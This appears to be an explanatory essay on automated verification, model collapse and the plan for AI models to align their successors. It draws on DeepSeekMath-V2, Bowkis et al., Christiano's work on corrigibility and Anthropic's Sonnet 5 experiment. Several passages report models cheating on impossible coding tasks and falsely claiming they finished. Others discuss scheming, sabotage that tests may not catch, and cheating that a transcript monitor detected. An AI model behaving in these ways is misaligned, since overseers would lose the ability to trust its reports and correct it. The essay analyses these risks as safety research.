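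If a misstatement makes a theorem false, people eventually notice, because nobody can prove the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false, and no proof of it will compile.

A misstatement that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof can compile and still establish less than readers think. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 theorems in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a program that labeled a paper "proved" whenever its code compiled would pass about 38 unchecked claims to the next model.

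Some statements are also too long to check easily. A recent formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of mid-November, Xena reported that nobody was known to claim they had checked all the important definitions.

A formal proof doesn't guarantee that what models write about it is correct. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. A successor could safely learn from the Lean proof that the hypothesis is true, but a mistaken explanation of why it is true could still pass from model to model.

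### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Running a program shows what it does, regardless of what any model expected. But a test covers only the inputs that a person or model chose, and whether the program passes depends on the result they listed as correct.

A model might write a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The program is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so tests that use only those years will all pass. It is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. The program is wrong for 6 of the 800 years from 1600 to 2399, so 100 tests on years chosen at random from that range would miss the bug about 47% of the time (0.9925^100).

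The outcome is worse if the model that wrote the tests holds the same false belief. It would list 1900 as a leap year, so a correct program would fail the tests and the wrong one would pass. Although the programs are actually run, their output is compared with an answer that came from the model.

Training on programs that pass such tests removes many errors and preserves those the tests miss, as filtering with a model judge does. But developers can improve tests without relying on a better model. They can expose the missed errors by adding century years to the tests, comparing the output with a published calendar or, for a simple program like this one, trying to prove formally that it follows the calendar rule.

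### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier that began with experts

Most mathematical proofs are in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to judge such proofs and then used it to train a model that writes them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training moved from labels made by experts to labels made by models.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list each proof's flaws and predict the mathematician's score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.

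A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Experts therefore scored the verifier's analyses too, and the researchers used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

The meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, but training had just rewarded the verifier for raising these ratings. The verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. These results are consistent with the verifier inventing fewer flaws, which was the aim, but experts did not measure the improvement.

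#### Rewards for agreeing with the verifier

The researchers next trained a generator to write a proof and assess it. The verifier's score for the proof accounts for 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on the generator's assessment, which must match the verifier's score and satisfy the meta-verifier. The table shows the reward when the meta-verifier fully approves of the assessment.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
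|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When the verifier finds a fatal flaw, the generator scores higher if it reports the flaw too. This helps because the researchers had observed that the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. But if the verifier misses a fatal flaw, a generator that reports it scores 0.76 instead of 1. The training therefore rewards the generator for reporting only the flaws that the verifier can detect.

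#### Labels without people

As the generator improved, mistakes in its proofs became harder to find, and the verifier needed labels for these proofs. Experts provided the labels at first, with the verifier suggesting possible flaws. In the last two rounds, an automatic process replaced the experts.

In this process, the verifier analyzes each proof many times. For each analysis that reports a flaw, several meta-verification runs vote on whether the flaw is real. If the votes confirm enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof gets a score of 1. The process discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

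Repeating the analysis works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of catching a flaw, 64 analyses would all miss it only 3.8% of the time. But if the verifier had learned that a false theorem was true, all 64 would accept a proof that used it. The process would then label the proof correct, and the next verifier would learn from that label.

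Shao and colleagues report good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgments in quality checks, but give no error rate. On this evidence, the loop started from grounded data, but in its last two rounds people checked the labels but did not produce them. Two rounds are too few to show whether errors would build up over many generations.

#### Which results experts graded

The final results mix grades from the verifier and from experts. The Olympiads in the table are leading contests for school students, and the Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates.

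| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems | DeepSeek's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Olympiad | DeepSeek's verifier | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs |
| International Olympiad 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, one in part |
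| Putnam 2024 | Experts | 118 of 120 points |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is weak evidence because DeepSeek had trained its generator to satisfy the verifier that graded all three. The contest results are much stronger evidence, since mathematicians judged the proofs and the best human score on that year's Putnam was 90. These results show that a model can learn a great deal from a largely automatic loop that began with expert labels. But the mathematicians graded only the proofs that scored highest after an extensive search, so their grades don't show how many flawed proofs the verifier accepted during training.

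By late 2026, developers also had the option of using AI to translate an ordinary proof into Lean. If the translation succeeds, Lean's kernel can check the proof in place of the verifier's opinion, and people need to check only the formal statement. Such a replacement is possible in few subjects outside mathematics and software.

### What an imperfect verifier does to training data

A verifier doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose a share p of a dataset's labels is wrong, and a verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − p)φ is larger than pψ, which is the same as

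p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simple classifier that sorts examples into two groups, trained on unlimited data, is always right below this threshold and always wrong above it. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 45% of the wrong ones could handle a dataset in which up to two thirds of the labels are wrong.

That tolerance depends on averaging over many examples, so it can hide failures on particular questions. A verifier that has learned the myth about window glass might keep 90% of the false explanations and 10% of the correct ones, which would lower the threshold for that question to 10%.

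Feng and colleagues also tested how much a good verifier could help. They trained a small model to compute eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix, and had it propose 50 answers to each problem. At least one answer was correct to within 1% on 60% of problems, but the answer the model rated most likely was correct on only 19%. The model often produced a correct answer but rated a wrong one higher.

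A stronger model isn't automatically a better verifier. Meta's language model Llama-2 wrote worse news summaries when the newer Llama-3 selected its training data than when Llama-2 selected the data itself. A verifier's usefulness depends on how well it separates the good answers of the particular model it is checking from the bad ones.

#### Early gains, then the verifier's bias

The verifier's own errors become more important over many generations. *Escaping Model Collapse* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that estimates a set of unknown numbers, generates data from its estimate and retrains on the data that a verifier accepts. The verifier has its own estimate of the numbers, which the researchers call its knowledge center, and rejects data too far from it. It reveals only whether it accepts each data point.

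The paper proves that if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's center. Apart from sampling noise, the average squared distance to that center shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up.

Suppose models are estimating a single number whose true value is 10, and the verifier's center is 10.5. The first model estimates 8, and each round closes 30% of the remaining distance to the verifier's center.

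| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 9.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 10.08 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 10.36 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 10.50 | 0.50 |

The error almost disappears by round 5, then grows until it equals the verifier's bias. The model still ends up better than it began, because that bias is smaller than the first model's error. With a verifier centered on 13, the final error would be 3, and filtering would have made the model worse. With an unbiased verifier, the estimate would approach the truth. A developer who watched only the first five rounds could not confidently predict which of these outcomes would follow.

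Experiments with images followed a similar pattern. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. In each round, a verifier kept the most realistic tenth of the images. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator came close to the quality of one trained directly on those images. Quality plateaued early or declined with weaker verifiers, and it degraded severely without filtering, an example of model collapse.

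They also retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping only those most similar to reference summaries. The model improved and then leveled off, while training without the filter brought no clear gain. The human-written references grounded this check, at least as a measure of resemblance.

The theorem assumes a fixed verifier and a single true answer, and language models don't fully meet either condition. For example, DeepSeek's verifier changed in every round, so its center could move.

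### Where outside checks should enter

Outside checks are scarce, so developers have to decide where to use them. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the point where outside information enters an AI system an anchor. They first ask whether the system's own record is enough to tell if it has gone wrong. If two situations leave identical records but the system has gone wrong in only one, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly, and adding more such monitors doesn't help.

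An invented citation is a simple case. A reference with names, a title and a year looks the same whether or not the paper exists, so only a search of the literature can show whether it's real. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist.

This argument shows that checking requires outside information, but it doesn't show that a person must do the checking. A program that searched a library catalog could catch many invented citations. Li and colleagues accept that machines can do such checks, but hold that only people should have the authority to set and revise a system's goals. That second claim is about who should decide, so it doesn't follow from the argument about records.

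#### Spacing the checks

For long tasks, the researchers calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step is correct with probability p, given that all earlier steps were, then L steps are all correct with probability p^L. To keep that probability from falling below a target τ, the largest spacing is ln τ / ln p steps, rounded down. With p at 95% and τ at 50%, that is 13 steps.

In their example of a 100-step task, each check repairs a faulty result 99% of the time. The chance that at least one of the eight checks leaves a fault is then at most 3.8%, compared with at most 1% for a single check at the end. The lower figure doesn't establish that checking once is better, because the 3.8% includes faults that a later check may repair. The formula also assumes that a check is as likely to repair errors accumulated over 100 steps as over 13, which seems unrealistic. The better reason to check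 along the way is that some steps are hard to undo.

Training a successor is probably hard to reverse. Correcting a false label is quick, but once a model has learned a belief from it, finding and removing that belief can be very difficult. Outside checks should therefore happen before the labels are used in training, as well as after the successor is finished.

Where people should focus their effort depends on the kind of work. If a program can check every output, as with formal proofs, people should concentrate on the specification. If developers can check only a sample, the important choices are which cases to sample and where the reference answers come from. A coding project can need both approaches, because a program can check whether all the code compiles, but tests cover only some of the software's behavior. For training data, Li and colleagues recommend deciding which original or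 authenticated material to keep.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee that errors get corrected. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two alone. Reviewers miss errors and sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. In the recurrence, a human check has its own rates of correcting and introducing errors, and developers need to measure both.

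### Claims with no cheap outside check

Some falsehoods are hard to remove because the evidence against them is missing, late or ambiguous. A historian can use a parish record to date a church window, but if the record burned, or if the only accounts of an event come from rival parties, experts may disagree indefinitely. Training a model on the majority view would then teach it to state a disputed claim as fact. It is much easier to check whether historians disagree than which of them is right, so an answer that describes the dispute can be verified even when neither side's account can.

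A long-range forecast eventually gets a clear answer, but the answer may come too late. If developers released a new generation every six months, a ten-year forecast would resolve after twenty generations, each of which could have learned the forecast from the one before. Checking forecasts for consistency can reveal some errors sooner. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2040, at least one of those numbers must be wrong. But consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong, and success at one-year forecasts is only weak evidence of skill at ten-year ones.

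A model's account of its own motives is even harder to check. Two models might produce the same labels and give the same explanation even though one aims to be accurate and the other aims to avoid correction, and researchers could not tell them apart from transcripts alone. Researchers can also look for evidence in the models' activations, or in how the models behave when they don't suspect a test. To interpret that evidence, researchers need models whose motives they already know. They usually get these by training a motive into a model on purpose, and a motive that arose without such training may look different.

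## When models align their own successors

A false claim that the next model is safe may be the hardest error to catch in a sequence of models. A model that has learned the myth about window glass gets some questions about glass wrong. But if a model wrongly reports that its successor is safe, developers may deploy an unsafe model, which then helps assess the next one. Developers also can't settle the question by experiment without letting a powerful model act where it could do serious harm.

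### The handover plan

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading plan for aligning AI systems far more capable than people. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are critics of the plan. In it, people and many copies of one AI agent, Agent N, work out how to align its successor, Agent N+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People hand over more of the work in each round.

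People have to establish for themselves that Agent 0 isn't scheming. After that, the hope is that each new agent is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so that the predecessor can still do the research needed to align it. Because Agent N+1 will do research too, assessing it also means estimating whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

Parts of the plan are already in use. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, running audits for misaligned behavior, and doing most of the transcript reading.

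### Ten assessments in a row

Suppose each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a 95% chance that all ten are right, each would need about a 99.5% chance of being right.

Accepting an unsafe model is a worse mistake than rejecting a safe one, because it can cause a disaster rather than a delay. If one successor in five were unsafe and assessors missed a quarter of the unsafe ones, there would be a 5% chance of accepting an unsafe successor in each generation. Over ten generations, the chance of this happening at least once would be 40%. Halving either the share of successors that are unsafe or the share of those that assessors miss would lower it to about 22%.

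The result would change if the assessments were correlated. If all ten relied on one method that had a 95% chance of working for every model and otherwise failed for every model, the chance of ten correct verdicts would be 95% instead of 60%. But if the method failed, all ten verdicts would be wrong, and the later ones would not reveal the earlier errors.

The 60% figure also leaves out repair, where a safe model follows an unsafe one. In the recurrence, let n be the 5% chance that an unsafe model follows a safe one, and let c be the chance of repair. If c is zero, the chance that the current model is unsafe reaches 40% after ten generations and keeps rising. If c is 50%, it levels off at n/(n + c), or about 9%. Much of the disagreement about the handover plan is about the size of c and whether one unsafe generation could do so much harm that later repairs wouldn't matter.

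### Judgments that people get wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They worry that research could look convincing but contain errors nobody has noticed, leading people to confidently deploy an unsafe model. They set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next model, since people would then know they had failed.

One argument starts from the premise that alignment research involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people consistently misjudge. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to judge. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost everyone can recognize one. It is much harder to judge how much an experiment on a small model deliberately trained to deceive reveals about a larger model not trained that way. Alignment researchers constantly face such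 questions because they can't directly observe whether a future model will misbehave. They instead measure substitutes, such as scores on honesty tests or signals in a model's activations, and then decide what the results imply.

The problem remains even when agents are given only well-defined tasks. An agent that tests a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, build a scenario, interpret what the model did and decide what to report. Each choice affects the evidence that people later use to judge whether the model is safe.

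### Mistakes that survive review

The next premise is that the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. Training agents to produce research that people approve of, like training them to satisfy a model judge, leaves or even rewards the mistakes that reviewers overlook. Human researchers seek approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect training to push agents toward it much harder.

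Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A person would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check the file name. Agents can also produce so much research that people have to rush their reviews, and some of their later arguments may be too hard for people to follow. If agents also start designing the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study aimed at improving that score.

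As evidence of such errors, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which models faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. But researchers could count these cases only because they detected them, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in alignment research written by AI than in research written by people, so the premise that they do is plausible but largely untested.

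### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if every study is sound, people can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each providing evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave, such as that training selects one of many personas a model learned in pretraining.

Suppose the odds that Agent N+1 is safe start at 1 to 1 and each of the ten papers, taken alone, doubles them. The odds rise to 1,024 to 1 (2^10) if the papers are independent, but only to 2 to 1 if they all repeat one piece of evidence. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, which would make all ten worthless.

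| The ten papers | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Are independent | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| Share an assumption that may be false | 9.9 to 1 | 9.2% |
| Repeat one piece of evidence | 2 to 1 | 33% |

In the middle case, a safe model always gets ten favorable papers. An unsafe model gets them with probability 1/1,024 if the assumption is true, but always gets them if it is false. Its overall chance of getting them is 0.9/1,024 + 0.1, or about 10.1%, and dividing 1 by this gives odds of 9.9 to 1. More papers of the same kind could never raise the odds above 10 to 1. Developers would learn more from one study that tested the assumption or did not rely on it.

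Some shared assumptions are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique to read activations. Others are harder to find, because the agents share weights and training data and the human reviewers may share biases. The correlations between the papers' errors can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, the arguments of every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

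One response is to have an agent choose a few key papers so that people have less evidence to combine, but they would then depend on the agent's judgment of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. Developers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original papers' conclusions. That would make the research easier to review, but if the original papers shared a mistake, the new studies could score well by reproducing it.

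### Learning from a wrong verdict

Scientists often recover from bad collective judgments. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the ether, although they had no good evidence for it. The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. This kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

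In alignment research, correction may come too late. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts it with ordinary AI development, where developers can try again if a mistake ruins a training run. They may not get another chance if there is a mistake in the argument that a powerful model won't cause a catastrophe.

This premise is strongest for models that could cause a catastrophe. If developers wrongly judged a weaker model to be safe, it would probably cause smaller incidents that people could survive and study, and those incidents would show that the assessment method was flawed. Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers can test their techniques on weaker models, but warn that the techniques may stop working on more capable ones. A capable model might also hide the relevant behavior. The AI Security Institute warns that its own tests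 might not catch a model that commits sabotage only when it is confident of succeeding.

### The case for self-repair

Paul Christiano gave an influential argument for optimism in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

An agent usually prefers to build agents that share its goals. If its goals are a slightly distorted version of what people want, it will pass on the distortion, and its successors may add more. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the goals of the people it works for. Even if it knows those goals only roughly, it can infer that people would want the next model to know them better, so it has a reason to help repair its own flaws and those of its successors.

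Suppose developers ask a corrigible but slightly overconfident model to prepare training data for its successor. If its past forecasts show the overconfidence, the model would tell the developers and suggest examples that teach the successor to express more doubt. A model that aimed only to make its successor like itself would have no reason to do this.

Christiano concludes that corrigibility creates "a broad basin of attraction". Developers wouldn't have to get the first model's goals exactly right, only close enough for the model to help correct the remaining flaws, just as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. If he is right, the correction rate c in the recurrence would be high for small flaws.

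Being close enough may not be very demanding, because a model doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to predict that people don't want it to lie to them or resist being switched off. Christiano expects more capable models to make such predictions better. This argument applies to models that are corrigible because people want them to be. A model that allows correction only as a means to its own long-term goals could turn against people if those goals differed even slightly from people's own.

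Christiano describes the argument as informal and simplified, and accepts that some small changes could push a model out of the basin. Models would also have to learn corrigibility in training, and what they learn might fail in unfamiliar situations. Little later work has tested such ideas. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility a model's only goal, says in an interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work has followed from the proposal.

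Christiano's argument answers sabotage better than it answers the problem Bowkis and colleagues raise, since they already assume that the agents aren't scheming. A corrigible model would tell people that its successor was unsafe, but only if it noticed. If it was wrong about what counts as evidence of safety, it would sincerely report that an unsafe successor was safe.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, extends the argument to cover this. Redwood hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which models are aligned, competent and wise enough to make their successors more so. It is fairly confident that something like this exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it would be to get models into it. If the models get a good start, Redwood puts the chance that they would successfully manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%, even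 with only about a month's lead over outside dangers such as rival AI projects. This figure is a judgment, and it leaves out the chance of failing to make a good start.

### Conditions for handing over

Carlsmith's immediate goal is for models to safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, possibly with people still supervising. This is more modest than leaving everything to AI. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of achieving it if people can evaluate the research, prevent scheming (or at least get good, safe work from models that scheme), and have enough time, data, computing power and staff.

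Carlsmith distinguishes empirical research, which people can check by experiment, from conceptual research, which they can check only by thinking and arguing about it. People have a much better record of judging empirical research, so Carlsmith proposes automating it first and using large amounts of it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

One such experiment would use an AI model whose training data left out recent results in string theory. Physicists from other fields would try to reproduce those results with the model's help, and researchers would compare their findings with the published work. In another, researchers would put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether a new method of review helped people find mistakes they had missed. In both cases, researchers would know the right answer, so they could measure how well the method worked before relying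 on it for questions whose answers they didn't know.

People can also evaluate how the research came about. An employer's code review might catch honest mistakes but not bugs an employee deliberately hid. Good evidence that the employee is honest can make up for this weakness. For AI models, such evidence could come from their activations or their behavior on tasks that people can check. But Carlsmith acknowledges that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect this step to go wrong.

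Joshua Clymer's 2025 plan, one of the plans Bowkis and colleagues draw on, compares AI agents with the people they would replace. It requires that the agents be better than those people at every relevant skill, and that they be at least as trustworthy and stay so until the task is finished. Clymer expects the second requirement to be harder to verify. The comparison makes sense because human oversight can fail too. If agents completed 10,000 research tasks a day, the people approving their work might be nominally in charge but have no idea whether it was sound.

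Clymer then argues that if the agents initially preserve their own safety as well as people would, they will also preserve the methods that keep them safe, so they should do as well at each later step. This requires that the agents not go wrong together. If they were all copies of one model, a single persuasive bad idea could spread through all of them, and nobody else would be there to notice. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that developers would have trouble meeting this requirement, even with models from different companies.

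Agents can meet a relative standard, doing no worse than the people they replaced, and still leave the next model unsafe. This happens when they miss a flaw that those people would also have missed.

Leike is more optimistic because the first models to take over this work would be only about as capable as human researchers, who could still read and understand what the models did. Leike also points to progress in automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behavior in another and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, and simple changes to the training data were often enough to improve alignment. Leike calls the audits very imperfect, however, and says Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria.

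### What each side has to assume

Bowkis and colleagues mostly agree with the plan's supporters that either the first model must not be scheming or people must be able to get safe work from it anyway. The table shows the main assumptions they disagree on.

| | For the plan to work | For undetected errors to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the next model | The current model or the people working with it can find them | The current model and its reviewers share the blind spot |
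| Evidence of safety | Some of it survives if a common assumption is false | Most of it depends on the same false assumption |
| Wrong verdicts | Failures in weaker models expose them | They come to light only once a model can cause a catastrophe |
| Time | Models can repair flaws before developers build the next generation | Capabilities advance faster than repairs |

The last row depends partly on competition. Redwood estimates that keeping models safe to rely on could take anywhere from almost no extra effort to ten times the effort of improving their capabilities. A company that expected a rival to overtake it might deploy the next model before finishing the repairs, even if its models were capable of making them.

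Both sides could be right about different flaws. A tendency to flatter users shows up in ordinary tests, so a model can measure it in its successor and train it away. A mistaken view of which tests count as evidence of safety is more likely to persist, because the model would use the same view to design the tests. Average alignment scores could then keep improving while the mistaken view remained and led the model to misjudge whether its successor is safe.

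### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a stronger model

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, describes an experiment on one step of the handover plan. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had gone through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods, and it had to address ten kinds of failure together, including deception, flattery and seeking power.

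The researchers scored each attempt with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. They measured the share of the safety gap closed, which is like the performance gap recovered except that the gap runs from the model's own starting score to a perfect score.

Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected solutions that made any of the ten failures significantly worse, led the model to refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested.

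This is good evidence that a model can correct known, measurable flaws in a somewhat stronger successor, but weaker evidence about overall safety. Petri scores are a proxy for how a model behaves in real use, and Sonnet 5 was directly optimizing for them, as the agents in Anthropic's April study did with their own score. Choosing the best of more than 50 attempts probably also inflated the result a little. Anthropic notes that it didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers often continue training, and later rewards for finishing tasks could bring back the behavior Sonnet 5 had removed.

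The same report's experiments on smaller models included stricter checks. Agents running Opus 4.8 worked on the ten failures one at a time, mostly using several benchmarks for each. Their best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and were effective on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. Using several measures therefore seems to make it harder to raise scores without changing the underlying behavior.

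Even then, the checks may have missed some damage. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but their test of instruction-following could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The average model's score on this test fell after training in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed. Separately, a monitoring model found attempted cheating in 2.4% of the research transcripts.

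Claude's best methods also outperformed proposals from experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. This is relevant to Clymer's first condition, that agents be more capable than the people they replace. But the agents could test and revise their methods many times and the researchers couldn't revise theirs, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

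The researchers chose failures they could measure, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about work that people can't judge reliably. Some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to improve. Sonnet 5 also didn't have to decide whether Opus 4.8 was safe to deploy, and the trained model didn't then align its own successor.

Researchers could test such verdicts directly by training a hidden flaw into a model and asking its predecessor to assess it. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Repeating either exercise with increasingly capable models would show whether assessors catch a larger or smaller share of the flaws. Because planted flaws may differ from accidental ones, the results would only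 approximate the true correction rate.
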